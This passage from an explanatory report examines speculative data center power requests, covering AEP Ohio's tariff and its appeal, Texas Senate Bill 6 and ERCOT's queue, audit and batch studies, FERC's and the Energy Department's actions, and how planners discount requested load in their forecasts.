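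AEP's own documents support much of this. In the tariff case, the company said it had deliberately kept overly speculative load out of its forecasts. In an earlier forecast that AEP submitted to PJM, more than 7 GW of the 8.1 GW of new load across its system had signed electric service agreements, and every addition through 2029 had some kind of signed agreement. In its November letter, AEP Ohio told applicants that it could formally submit their load to PJM only after they had signed. The tariff therefore didn't cut 24,000 MW from the forecast that affects customers' bills, and if anything, the new contracts gave AEP Ohio 5,642 MW to add to it.

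If AEP Ohio never put the 30,000 MW in its forecast, that number can't have raised capacity prices. This weakens the manufacturers' claim that inflated forecasts are already raising bills through PJM's capacity market. Any inflation in the forecast would have to come from the projects that AEP did report, including the ones with contracts.

Those contracts deserve more scrutiny than the waiting list. About 68% of the 17,861 MW comes from agreements signed before the tariff, when the minimum charge was 65%. These customers never went through the new four-step process, and AEP Ohio's results can't show how many would have signed on the stricter terms. AEP Ohio says their exemption from those terms could change in its pending rate case. The other 5,642 MW rests on firmer commitments, but a customer that pays all its minimum charges may still use less power than it contracted for.

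The power suppliers' association also questioned AEP Ohio's planning. In March 2023, the month the pause began, the company filed a long-term forecast with almost no load growth. Its 2024 forecast also showed far less growth than the company described to PUCO a month later in its tariff application. AEP Ohio's caution about speculative requests explains part of the gap, but it doesn't easily explain why the company forecast almost no growth when it was about to stop accepting data centers because so many had already signed.

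### The appeal

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the manufacturers asked PUCO to reconsider, but the commission refused in September 2025, News From The States reported. The manufacturers appealed to the Ohio Supreme Court in early November. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association argues in *OMA Takes PUCO to Ohio Supreme Court Over Discriminatory Energy Tariff* (2025) that the tariff discriminates against customers that use a lot of power and could become a precedent for treating manufacturers the same way. It also argues that PUCO relied on speculation about future demand and that AEP Ohio imposed the pause without the commission's approval.

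The manufacturers' discrimination argument is in tension with the settlement they signed, which would have put factories above 50 MW under stricter terms wherever the grid was short of capacity. Their position is consistent if they object to singling out an industry rather than to strict terms in general. They also dispute that the tariff protects other customers. Their expert witness testified that it could "create several billion dollars in new costs to customers," according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025).

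AEP answered that data centers would pay their "fair share" of the upgrades they need and that firm contracts would prevent stranded investment, according to Mahoning Matters. The consumers' counsel also defended the tariff in a brief filed on 24 March 2026, Scioto Post reported. Prabhakar wants the court to overturn the tariff. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

PUCO (2026) went further in August, ordering AEP Ohio to protect its other customers from data centers' effect on energy prices. The manufacturers have urged Governor-elect Amy Acton to make all five commissioners interview to keep their jobs, according to The Times Leader's *Ohio utilities commission pushes back on manufacturing sector's complaints* (2026), and they still blame inflated data center projections for their higher rates.

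## What do Texas and the federal government require?

AEP Ohio's tariff applies to one utility's customers, while a 2025 Texas law covers large loads across ERCOT's whole grid, which has the largest known queue in the country.

### The size of the Texas queue

In April 2026, ERCOT was assessing more than 410 GW of large-load requests. The total reached 438 GW in June, with almost 90% of it from data centers (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*). By early August it was 474 GW, more than five times the record for power use on ERCOT's grid, which is about 85 GW.

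ERCOT says its forecasts are wrong because of the influx of data centers, and it has started to adjust them. If the forecasts were right, Texas would have to more than quadruple its energy production in six years, according to ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026).

Utilities' own totals are also hard to interpret. In August, *Oncor weighs impact of Texas data center freeze* (Penrod, 2026) reported that Oncor had a pipeline of nearly 300 GW, more than three times the ERCOT grid's record peak demand. A pipeline can include early inquiries, so subtracting Oncor's total from ERCOT's 474 GW wouldn't give the other utilities' share.

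### What Senate Bill 6 requires

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025), usually called Senate Bill 6, passed the Senate 31 to 0 and the House 103 to 25. It took effect on 20 June 2025, according to NRG Energy's *NRG Comments on Large Load Interconnection Standards* (2025). The law specifies which requirements the Public Utility Commission of Texas, the state regulator, must impose, and mostly lets the commission set the amounts. The commission must support business development while limiting stranded costs and keeping the grid reliable.

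The requirements apply to a new or expanded connection if the total load at a single site would exceed 75 MW. For example, a 60 MW data center adding 20 MW is covered because the site would reach 80 MW. The commission can lower the threshold but can't raise it. Anyone who buys the project takes on the same obligations. City-owned utilities and cooperatives can add their own requirements.

Texas requires a developer to tell the utility about a "substantially similar" request elsewhere in the state only if approval of that request would lead the developer to change, delay or withdraw the current one. A developer that says it intends to build at both sites does not have to disclose the other request, even if it has money for only one. Developers that do disclose may anonymize competitively sensitive details.

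The law does solve part of the confidentiality problem. Utilities can't sell what a developer discloses and can share it only with the commission and ERCOT, which can also demand any information it needs for transmission planning. ERCOT can therefore compare requests from Dallas with requests from Houston, but not with requests in other states.

A developer must also prove that it controls the site through ownership, a lease or another legal interest the commission accepts. It pays a flat fee of at least $100,000 for the first screening study, and pays again if it later asks for more power. If the study costs less than the fee, the utility credits the difference toward the developer's equipment or connection costs at the same site.

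For the financial commitment, the law lists three acceptable forms and lets the commission add others:

- security at a fixed amount per megawatt;
- a contribution in aid of construction;
- security under an agreement to pay for major equipment or services before the final contract.

The refund rule is the part of the law that matters most for speculation because, as the earlier deposit formula shows, a deposit returned on withdrawal does much less to keep weak projects out. After deducting anything the customer owes, the utility must refund per-megawatt security, "in whole or in part", as the customer meets its load ramp, if the customer withdraws, or if another customer is to get the capacity. The words "in part" seem to leave the commission room to let utilities keep some of the money, but a developer that withdraws without unpaid bills has a strong claim to most of it.

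Senate Bill 6 also requires the commission to make large loads contribute to the cost of connecting them and to review how Texas divides the cost of its transmission grid. Texas divides it according to demand at the peak moment in each of four summer months, a method called four coincident peak. A 500 MW data center that cuts its use to 50 MW at those four moments can pay for transmission all year as if it were a 50 MW customer. Other customers then pay more, even if the grid was expanded for the full 500 MW. The law gives the commission until 31 December 2026 to amend its rules so that transmission charges assign costs appropriately.

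### What happens in a power emergency

Senate Bill 6 also makes large customers reduce their power use in an emergency, because a data center that passes every check can still overload the grid when power is short. Developers are therefore paying for service that can be cut back, although these rules don't test whether a project is real.

Customers must tell the utility about backup generators that can supply at least half of the site's demand and can't send power to the grid. When ERCOT is close to an emergency, it can warn these customers that they may have to act. Once it has used nearly all the reserves it can buy in its market, it can have the utility order them to run the generators or cut their load. A 300 MW data center with 200 MW of diesel generators would be covered, because they can supply two-thirds of its demand. Emissions limits still apply, so a site whose air permit doesn't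 allow the generators to run might have to cut its load instead.

If that isn't enough, ERCOT orders utilities to disconnect customers. Large customers that connected to high-voltage lines after 31 December 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility include them in these cuts, apart from certain critical industrial and natural gas sites. The law also creates a voluntary program in which ERCOT pays customers of 75 MW or more to cut their power use on at least 24 hours' notice. Customers that already cut back when wholesale prices rise can't join, presumably so that ERCOT doesn't pay for reductions that would have happened anyway.

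Some developers plan to avoid the wait for a grid connection by building beside an existing power plant. This can leave less power for other customers, because the plant may have been supplying the grid for years. The developer's partner must notify ERCOT, which has 120 days to study the effect. The commission then has 60 days to approve the deal, reject it or set conditions, and if it misses the deadline, the deal goes ahead. If the plant supplied power on demand before the deal, the conditions must ensure that at least as much is available to the grid when ERCOT expects an emergency.

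In July 2026, the commission applied these provisions to two large loads that shared a site with a power project. The applicant argued that the second load didn't need its own curtailment condition. Utility Dive reported that the commissioners disagreed, because leaving the second load running while the first shut down would defeat the purpose. The gas producer BKV and a trade group of power companies had warned that such conditions could discourage similar projects. The commission's staff said neither had standing, since the law limits who can take part in these cases, and the final order didn't address their arguments.

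### How the commission softened its rules

Senate Bill 6 left the commission to write rules to implement these requirements. On 12 March 2026, the commission voted to publish a draft, which *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*, by Boldt of the law firm Greenberg Traurig, described as imposing substantial financial obligations on data centers. The final version, adopted in September, is milder: it drops a nonrefundable fee and gives projects more time to start using power, according to *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026). *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026), from the small technology site Novaknown, gives the adoption date as 18 September and is the source for most of the amounts below. The draft study fees come from the Compute Law Blog.

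| Term | Draft, March 2026 | Adopted, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Study fee | At least $100,000 below 250 MW and $300,000 from 250 MW, plus any extra study costs | Flat $100,000 |
| Nonrefundable fee | $50,000 per MW | None |
| Project behind schedule | Earlier deadlines | Utility reports unused capacity to ERCOT once the project is 24 months late |

For a 500 MW project, the final study fee is $100,000, or $200 per megawatt. This is about seven times the refundable deposit of $28 per megawatt that ERCOT used to require, so Novaknown's headline is right only in comparison with the draft. AEP Ohio charges the same fee for a project of that size, but an Ohio developer then has to post far more money before anything gets built.

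Dropping the nonrefundable fee can be justified because a refundable deposit would deter weak projects almost as well and cost strong ones much less. On a 500 MW project, the fee would have been $25 million, which the developer would have lost whether or not the project succeeded. A developer would lose a $25 million deposit only if it gave up, so the deposit would cost an average of $5 million for a developer with an 80% chance of success and $23.75 million for one with a 5% chance.

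But the commission didn't replace the fee with a deposit of this kind. Under the final rule, when ERCOT learns that a late customer isn't using its capacity, the utility deducts any unpaid bills from the customer's security and returns the rest.

How much this deters speculators depends on what it costs them to provide the security. The draft set the security at $50,000 per megawatt, according to the Compute Law Blog. At that rate a 500 MW project would post $25 million, and a bank letter of credit at 2% a year would cost $500,000. With the $100,000 study fee, the developer would spend $600,000 in the first year. A speculator with a 5% chance of making $20 million would still apply, because that chance is worth $1 million. One that had to borrow the $25 million at 10% would spend $2.6 million and probably stay out. So refundable security mostly keeps out speculators who are short of credit.

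NRG Energy, which sells electricity in Texas, had suggested security of only $10,000 per megawatt, or $5 million for the same project. But it also wanted customers to pay the full cost of the equipment that connects them. That would protect other customers from most of the loss on a dedicated substation, although it wouldn't cover new regional lines. NRG's commercial interest in letting data centers connect easily may explain the low figure. But there is a good argument for its approach, because the utility needs less security against an unpaid bill if the customer has already paid for the substation.

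The 24-month allowance is harder to defend as a way of freeing capacity. A data center due to start in January 2029 could go without using any power until January 2031 before the utility had to report it. Developers need some leeway, but at AEP Ohio a delay of more than 12 months can leave the customer owing the full cost of construction. If the Texas grid has room for only one of two projects, the second project's developer may have to wait two years to learn that the first won't go ahead.

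The draft also accepted an option to buy or lease land as proof of site control, alongside a deed or a lease of at least five years, so it would do little to keep out land speculators.

### From single studies to batches

Senate Bill 6 determines who can apply, but not how ERCOT should study 474 GW of applications. ERCOT used to study applications one at a time. Each study had to assume that the projects ahead of it would be built, so a single withdrawal could invalidate all the later studies.

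In a batch study, engineers study many requests together. If four developers each ask for 400 MW on a line with room for 500 MW, the engineers can design one upgrade for the missing 1,100 MW instead of a series of small ones. All four developers get their results at about the same time.

On 18 June 2026 the state regulator, the Public Utility Commission of Texas, approved the change. The commission said in its press release, *PUCT approves new ERCOT process to manage electricity requests from data centers* (2026), that the new process would manage the growth in requests more effectively while keeping power reliable for homes and businesses.

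Speculative requests are still a problem when ERCOT studies projects in batches, and they can affect more projects. If two of the four developers withdraw after the study, the shortage falls from 1,100 MW to 300 MW, and the planned upgrade is far too big. The engineers then have to redo the study for everyone left in the batch. Under the old system, a withdrawal affected only the projects behind it in the queue. As ERCOT studies more projects together, it matters more that each is likely to be built, so the refundable security is poorly suited to the new process.

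ERCOT calls the first group Batch Zero. It is meant for projects that had already made progress under the old system, while newer requests wait for later batches. CenterPoint, the wires company in Houston, expected about 14 GW of its projects to qualify, according to *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection* (Walton, 2026). The company also expected its load to grow by 50% by the end of 2029, mostly because of data centers. Qualifying only gets a project into the study, and the grid may not have room for all 14 GW when developers want it.

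There are no first results to judge the new process by. Less than seven weeks after the commission approved it, the governor stopped it.

### The governor's audit

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on new data center connections to ERCOT's grid, pending an audit of the queue. Walton (2026) reported in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* that ERCOT postponed Batch Zero as a result. Developers must disclose who owns each project, how it is financed, how much water it will use and how it will affect the community. Those that refuse could lose access to the grid, according to Patel (2026) in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*.

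Ownership may be the most useful of these for finding duplicate requests, because ERCOT could use the parent companies' names to link applications that a developer filed through separate companies. The financial information should help it find projects without backers. ERCOT can learn little about whether a developer will build from water use and community impact, but they matter to residents who oppose data centers.

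Abbott's order covered every data center in the queue. Less than two weeks later, ERCOT officials told the commission that the audit would involve about 250 to 300 projects, most of them data centers, with a combined demand of 200 GW, according to ABC13 Houston's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026). That averages roughly 670 to 800 MW per project and makes up about 42% of the power requested in the whole queue. By mid-September, ERCOT was planning to survey more than 400 data centers, according to Weber's *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026). The two counts may cover different groups, so they don't show how much the audit grew.

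Walton (2026) reported in August, in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*, that ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December. Neither the audit's findings nor any Batch Zero results had been reported by early December 2026. The most useful finding will be how many gigawatts belong to developers that failed to answer, or answered without showing any land or financing, because that would be much better evidence about speculation than the size of the queue.

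The pause also costs serious developers money. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports a BloombergNEF estimate that the pause could delay 49.8 GW of data center load and cost projects up to $15 billion. Spread evenly, $15 billion is about $300,000 per megawatt, or $150 million for a 500 MW data center, which is 1,500 times the study fee. Even if the estimate is several times too high, the pause costs developers more than the $25 million fee that the state dropped in September would have.

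Some power companies still welcomed the pause. Executives at Sempra, Oncor's parent company, said they supported it because they wanted a lasting solution as public opposition grew, Penrod reported. Vistra's James Burke said in August that he would "like to see the queues culled" (DiGangi, 2026, *Vistra supports Texas data center pause, execs say*). He later said on Vistra's 6 November earnings call that speculation had inflated the queues, according to Howland.

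Vistra sells power and owns many power plants in Texas. It would gain from new data centers, so Burke had some reason to talk up demand, which makes the admission more credible. But an owner of existing plants also gains if other companies build fewer new ones, and doubts about future demand can discourage them from building. Burke's statement supports the general view, shared by ERCOT, that 474 GW is too high. It doesn't include an estimate of how much of the queue is speculative, so it doesn't help anyone choose a better number.

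### Why federal rules are a separate matter

The Federal Power Act of 1935 divides electricity regulation between the federal government and the states. FERC regulates transmission across state lines and wholesale sales, in which one company buys power to resell it. States regulate retail sales to the customers who use the power, and the local wires that deliver it. They also generally decide where companies can build power plants and lines.

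FERC's authority depends on electricity moving in interstate commerce. ERCOT's grid lies entirely within Texas and has only limited links to the two large grids that cover the rest of the country, so FERC doesn't regulate its prices or decide who connects to it, though it does oversee reliability standards there. Texas could therefore create one set of rules through state law, its regulator and its grid operator without federal approval. Some parts of the state, including El Paso and much of the Panhandle, are on the other grids and fall under FERC.

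Elsewhere, a large data center can fall under both state and federal regulation. In Ohio, for example, it buys its service from AEP Ohio on terms set by the state commission, but it may connect to a high-voltage line that is part of PJM's interstate network, which FERC regulates. The Federal Power Act doesn't mention data centers, and for most of its history there was little reason to ask which regulator should control a customer's connection to such a line. For more than 20 years, FERC has set the terms for connecting power plants to the interstate grid, while utilities and states have handled customers' connections.

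### The Energy Department's request

On 23 October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to take on a larger role. He exercised a rarely used power to propose rules to the commission, which is independent of the Energy Department but has to consider such a proposal. He wanted a decision by 30 April 2026.

The proposal covered loads above 20 MW that connect directly to interstate transmission lines, a lower threshold than the 75 MW in Texas. Developers would face standard study deposits, readiness requirements and penalties for withdrawing, and would pay for all the grid upgrades their projects needed. Customers that agreed to cut their use when the grid was short of power could get a faster study. Grid operators would study data centers and power plants together where possible.

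Much of this came from rules that FERC adopted for power plants in 2023. Those rules made developers of wind, solar and gas projects show control of their land, put up more money and pay a penalty if they withdrew late and harmed other projects. The penalties are the biggest difference from Texas, where a developer that withdraws mostly gets its security back.

State regulators objected, including through their national association, NARUC. They argued that data centers are retail customers, and that states should decide when and on what terms retail customers get service. State commissions also have to approve the prices through which utilities recover their costs. If FERC ordered a connection and the data center never opened, the state's residents could have to pay part of the cost even though their own regulator hadn't agreed to it.

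The Energy Department replied that it wanted to regulate only the connection to the transmission line, leaving retail sales and the choice of sites to the states. This has some logic, because a 500 MW data center changes the flow of power on an interstate line about as much as a 500 MW power plant does, and FERC already regulates the plant's connection. But power plants sell at wholesale, which puts them under FERC's authority anyway, while a data center normally buys at retail. The comparison therefore supports the department's position better on engineering grounds than on legal ones.

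The effect of a federal rule would also depend on how it fitted with state tariffs. A developer in Ohio could have to pay a federal deposit for its place in the transmission study and then post collateral with AEP Ohio. That would test the project twice, but a small developer would have to raise both sums before it had a tenant.

### What FERC has done so far

On 18 June 2026, seven weeks after Wright's deadline and the same day the Texas commission approved batch studies, FERC told the regional grid operators to fix their own rules on data centers. It used orders to show cause, in which it identifies a likely problem and requires the grid operator to either defend its rules or propose better ones. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reported that FERC kept the operators on a "short leash," though it did less than the Trump administration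 wanted.

This approach let FERC avoid writing one set of readiness requirements for the whole country for now, though it could still do so later. Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators didn't deal with the problems, adding, "I say this not as a threat, but as a statement of duty" (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

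In October, FERC rejected most of a PJM plan that would have let it cut off large loads that had not brought enough new generation with them. FERC said the plan intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared to be discriminatory, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*. State regulators had made the same jurisdictional objection to the Energy Department's proposal. The decision shows that FERC is willing to turn down a grid operator on these grounds even when the region is short of capacity. It doesn't settle whether FERC can set deposits for data centers, because a deposit for a transmission study is different from an order to stop using power.

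That month the Energy Department also made a filing at FERC that *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) called rare. The department argued for continuous tracking of whether each project enters service or "is delayed, reduced, or cancelled," so that the customers who made new power plants necessary can be charged for them. Most of the requirements described so far test a project before or when it signs a contract. Tracking would show what happened afterwards, and after a few years it would give planners a record of how many requests turn into data centers, which they badly lack. Tracking would recover money only if the customers had also signed contracts that made them pay.

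Five grid operators had filed their proposed changes by mid-November, and *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) describes the plans as sweeping but distinct. PJM proposed the biggest change to the queue. It would study requests from large loads and power plants together in a single one-year review, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). Other operators concentrated on flexible demand, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and making costs clearer.

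A joint review could help PJM estimate more accurately how many new lines it needs. If a 500 MW data center and a 500 MW gas plant are proposed near each other, the plant can supply the data center, and together they may need fewer new lines than two separate studies would suggest. A joint review would also give PJM a queue for large loads, which it could check for duplicate requests across all the states it serves.

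John Miller of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, whose members include large technology companies, argued on 1 December that the plan would slow down both new power plants and new customers. In *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, Miller (2026) calls it a "mega queue." The association has a stake in the matter because its members want connections quickly, but the worry is reasonable. Many power plants already drop out of PJM's queue, and in a joint study a canceled gas plant could force engineers to redo the work for a data center that was ready to build. PJM would need strict entry requirements for both power plants and data centers, and states could raise the same objection to the data center requirements.

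FERC had not decided on the November proposals by early December 2026. Until it does, a developer in PJM's region mainly has to satisfy the local utility and the state commission, and the deposit it risks losing if it withdraws depends on the state it chose.

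## How do planners estimate how much requested power will be used?

Deposits and contracts remove some weak requests from a queue, but planners still have to estimate how much power the rest will use. Most multiply each request by the chance that the developer completes the project and by the share of the requested power the data center is likely to use, then add up the results.

### The formula

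For any given year:

expected demand = sum over all projects of (requested MW × chance of completion × share used × share of the load ramp reached)

A data center's utilization factor is its highest demand divided by the power it requested. It is usually well below 100%, because developers leave room for expansion and the computers rarely all run at full power at once. A data center that requests 300 MW and has a utilization factor of 70% peaks at 210 MW. If its load factor, or average use as a share of that peak, is 90%, it averages 189 MW.

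Suppose ten developers each request 300 MW, and each project has a 30% chance of completion and would use 70% of its power.

10 × 300 MW × 0.3 × 0.7 = 630 MW

The planner should expect 630 MW of demand from the 3,000 MW requested. If all the projects start in the same year and increase their power use evenly over seven years, expected demand grows by 90 MW a year. These estimates depend on the accuracy of the percentages used. If the real chance of completion is 15%, expected demand is 315 MW.

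### Why the average can mislead

A project adds 210 MW if completed and nothing if canceled. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from the average, is 210 × √(0.3 × 0.7), or about 96 MW, for one project. If the ten outcomes are independent, the standard deviation of the total is 96 × √10, or about 304 MW, and a utility that builds for 840 MW, enough for four projects, has about a 15% chance of building too little.

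If all ten projects depend on the same AI financing, they succeed or fail together. Expected demand is still 630 MW, but the standard deviation rises to about 962 MW because there is a 70% chance of no demand and a 30% chance of 2,100 MW. The 840 MW of equipment would either stand idle or fall 1,260 MW short.

Real queues fall somewhere in between. The projects have different landowners and county boards, but many rely on the same few tenants, lenders and chip suppliers. Even a correlation of 0.3 between each pair of projects would raise the standard deviation to about 585 MW. Projects competing for the same tenant are negatively correlated, because one can succeed only if the others fail.

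Averages also work badly for a single location. Xie and colleagues point out that large loads cluster geographically, so errors about where and when they connect don't cancel out. A substation for one of the ten projects will need to supply either 210 MW or nothing. If the utility sizes it for the expected 63 MW, it will be 147 MW too small if the project is built and unneeded if it isn't.

### California's percentages

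The California Energy Commission, the state's energy planning agency, uses this method and publishes its factors. In December 2025, seven utilities reported 23,278 MW of data center requests to the commission. Its *Supporting Document for the 2025 IEPR Forecast* (2026) explains how the commission turned these requests into two forecasts, a planning forecast for the whole state and a higher one for local lines. In both, the commission assumes that a data center's peak demand will be 67% of the power it requested.

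| Status of the request | Requested | Chance of completion, planning / local | Expected peak, planning | Expected peak, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed agreement | 5,086 MW | 70% / 100% | 2,385 MW | 3,408 MW |
| Active application | 9,587 MW | 33% / 50% | 2,120 MW | 3,212 MW |
| Inquiry | 8,604 MW | 0% / 10% | 0 MW | 576 MW |
| Extra for Silicon Valley Power | | 100% / 100% | 350 MW | 185 MW |
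| Total by 2040 | 23,278 MW | | 4,855 MW | 7,381 MW |

The planning forecast includes 21% of the requested power, and the local forecast includes 32%. The commission uses higher percentages for local lines so that they will have enough capacity if more projects go ahead than expected. This makes sense given the substation problem, but it increases the risk of building too much.

The commission makes an exception for Silicon Valley Power, the city utility of Santa Clara. It counts all the utility's requests as certain, even inquiries, because a new project usually replaces any that drops out. This is a forecast for the area rather than for individual projects, and it depends on new applicants continuing to arrive. If AI financing became scarce, the replacements could disappear along with the original projects.

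Measured peak demand at Silicon Valley Power's existing data centers has been at or below 67% of the requested power, so the commission chose 67%, the top of the range. New AI data centers may use a larger share. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that large training jobs run thousands of chips at or near their rated power for days or months. The whole site may still use less than it requested, since its developer may have asked for room to grow.

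There is less evidence for the chances of completion. The commission relied on what utilities told it about past completions, withdrawals, duplicate requests and on-site power, and it acknowledges that California has a limited record of large data centers coming online. It listed "lack of historical record" among its forecasting challenges in its slides for a January hearing, the California State Assembly's *Energy Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The 70% and 33% are therefore informed judgments. If the chance for signed agreements were 50% instead of 70%, the planning forecast would fall by about 600 MW.

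Commission staff also changed the start date to 2028 for applicants who said they would start in 2025 but had no signed agreement. The California Energy Commission's *2025 IEPR Forecast* (2026) replaced the schedules of projects above 40 MW that planned to use more than half their capacity, or more than 100 MW, in the first year. In the planning forecast, those projects grow evenly over seven years.

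The same presentation mentions that staff had removed about 1,500 MW of double-counted data centers from a separate list of customers waiting for power from Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which serves much of northern and central California. So planners can create duplicates themselves when they combine lists.

California also raised its forecast of data center demand in 2040 by about 29% in a year. In early 2025, the California Energy Commission (2025) reported feedback that its previous forecast was too low, along with concerns about double counting. The new planning forecast put total demand in 2040 at about 5,800 MW, including the 1,000 MW already running, up about 1,300 MW from the year before.

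State agencies and California's grid operator then kept using the older forecast, rather than the new one, for long-range planning of power plants and the main transmission network, partly because they were unsure about data centers. At the California Energy Commission's *IEPR Commissioner Workshop on Energy Demand Forecast Inputs and Assumptions* (2026) in August, staff said they wanted to return to a single forecast and were considering building permits and financial milestones as new evidence. Draft results are due on 14 December 2026.

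PG&E's own forecast uses a utilization factor of 75% by 2031. For a 300 MW request, this gives a peak of 225 MW, compared with 201 MW under the state's assumption. Conde (2026) said in *PG&E Data Center Forecasting* that the utility expected to lower its near-term assumptions. PG&E has usage records for about 120 data centers, but it could compare actual with requested power for only a small subset.

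### How Texas cut its utilities' forecasts

ERCOT collects forecasts from the companies that own the wires. These forecasts can include projects with signed agreements and projects covered only by an "officer letter." Texas RE (2026), the organization that monitors reliability on ERCOT's grid, describes this letter as a statement of confidence that a customer will connect even though it hasn't signed. In 2025, officer letters accounted for 36% of the new large load expected by summer 2026 and 59% of the load expected by summer 2030.

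That year, the utilities' figures implied a peak of 218 GW in 2031. ERCOT cut this to about 145 GW. It assumed that projects would start about six months late and that data centers would draw roughly half the power they had requested, and made a further cut for projects backed by officer letters. RTO Insider's *ERCOT* (2025) reported that the adjustments were based on historical data and still left 60 GW of growth by 2031.

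In 2026, ERCOT considered the utilities' figures too large to use even as a starting point. ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) put the preliminary peak at 278,003 MW in 2029 and 367,790 MW in 2032, the latter more than four times the grid's record. ERCOT said this preliminary forecast was "not a prediction of what will be built." Oncor alone reported about 5,000 MW of new large load for 2026 and nearly 110,000 MW by 2032, according to Texas Scorecard.

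ERCOT offered the state's utility commission two ways to reduce the figure. It could check what share of the data centers and similar projects due by 1 March 2026 had started, and apply that share to the rest. Or it could count only the projects that qualified as "base load" in Batch Zero, its first group study. ERCOT (2026) describes these as mature, fully studied projects. Less advanced projects would either go into the study, to find out how much power the grid could supply, or wait for a later batch. ERCOT expected a little over 100 GW of roughly 450 GW to either qualify as base load or be studied in Batch Zero.

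ERCOT preferred the Batch Zero option, and the commission chose it on 18 June. In the formula, this option replaces California's percentages with a 100% chance for projects that pass the test and 0% for all others. Planners can check whether a project has completed its studies, which leaves less room for dispute than deciding whether 33% is the right number. But a project can finish its studies and still lose its lender, and some excluded projects will eventually open.

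The choice also made the forecast depend on a process that soon stopped. ERCOT was supposed to classify the projects by 7 August and produce an adjusted forecast by mid-August, but the governor's pause came first. The pause wouldn't have affected the other option, which needed only records of projects that were already due.

### PJM's vetting

PJM also starts with the large loads its utilities submit, then applies its own guidelines on how quickly those loads will ramp up and how much of their requested power they will use. The contract and deposit details it began collecting in 2026 should help it distinguish firm commitments from speculative requests.

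These judgments affect bills through PJM's capacity auction. A 500 MW data center adds about 470 MW to the capacity requirement if PJM counts it in full, but only about 315 MW if PJM assumes California's 67% utilization. If PJM also applied the 70% chance of completion that California assigns to a signed project, the data center would add about 220 MW.

An average is more useful across PJM's whole region than at a single substation, because the region is large enough for the successes and failures of many unrelated projects to balance out. Averaging offers little protection against a fall in AI investment, which would hit projects in Virginia, Ohio and Pennsylvania at the same time.

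A signed contract doesn't determine how much power a customer will use. A planner who treats the contract as a forecast may buy too much capacity, even if the customer pays for some of the unused power through a minimum demand charge.

### Are there enough chips and power plants?

Regional forecasts can each look reasonable and still add up to more data centers than companies could equip. Analysts can check for this by estimating how many AI chips manufacturers will produce and how much power those chips would need.

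A recent Nvidia rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 AI chips and draws 190 to 230 kilowatts, according to Mughees and colleagues. Cooling and electrical losses can raise a data center's total draw to 1.1 to 1.2 times what its computers use. A data center that draws 1 GW could therefore run about 3,600 to 4,800 of these racks, with 260,000 to 345,000 chips. The range is wide even for a single model of rack, and a national estimate has to cover many kinds of chip.

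The consultancy London Economics International published a check of this kind in July 2025. It added up regional forecasts of US data center growth through 2030 and compared the total with expected chip production. The new data centers would need about 90% of the world's new chips, but US buyers accounted for less than half of global demand. If half the chips went to the United States, they would support only about 56% of the forecast growth.

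The Southern Environmental Law Center, which has opposed utilities' plans for new gas plants, commissioned the study. The method is sound, but the result depends on a 2025 estimate of chip production. If manufacturers supplied 80% more chips than the study assumed, sending half of them to the US would be enough to account for all the forecast growth. Chips that draw more power would have a similar effect. The comparison also doesn't show which regions' forecasts are too high.

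The supply of generation also limits how much of the requested power can be used. Ascend Analytics, which sells energy forecasts and software, estimated that more than 80% of the new large loads seeking connection in Texas won't have matching generation by 2030, as Wilden (2026) reported in *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth*. Ascend Analytics' *ERCOT Load Continues to Reach Record Highs* forecasts a 2030 peak of 120 GW, less than half the 278 GW in ERCOT's preliminary forecast for 2029.

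A developer with money and a tenant may still have to wait for power or build its own plant, so a shortage of power plants doesn't show that the requests are speculative. But for a planner deciding how large a transmission line to build by 2030, the reason matters less than the fact that the demand won't be there yet.

### How have past forecasts turned out?

Few planners can yet check old requests against the meters of finished data centers, because most large requests are recent.

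Texas has some of the most detailed public figures. In March 2026, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had about 410 GW of large-load requests, according to LLI Radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an unofficial site that compiles ERCOT's reports. ERCOT had approved 9,042 MW to start using power and had observed 3,883 MW in use.

The 3,883 MW is less than 1% of the requests, but this isn't a completion rate, because most of the projects were never supposed to be open by 2026. It is more useful to compare it with the 9,042 MW that customers had permission to use, of which they were using 43%. Some hadn't opened yet and others were still filling up, so that share could eventually be a good deal higher. However, ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) measures use by adding up each project's highest demand to date, even if the peaks came on different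 days, so the most these customers ever drew at one time was probably lower than 3,883 MW.

ERCOT's preliminary forecast for 2026 was also too high. ERCOT lowered it from as much as 112 GW to between 90 and 98 GW, a cut of 13% to 20% for a year that had already begun, according to the Sierra Club's *Texas Transmission Series Part 1* (2026). Demand in Texas did grow that summer. Weekly average peaks from late July all exceeded a record set in 2023, as DiGangi (2026) reported in *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs*. But population and economic growth also raise demand, so the new record doesn't show how many data centers arrived on time.

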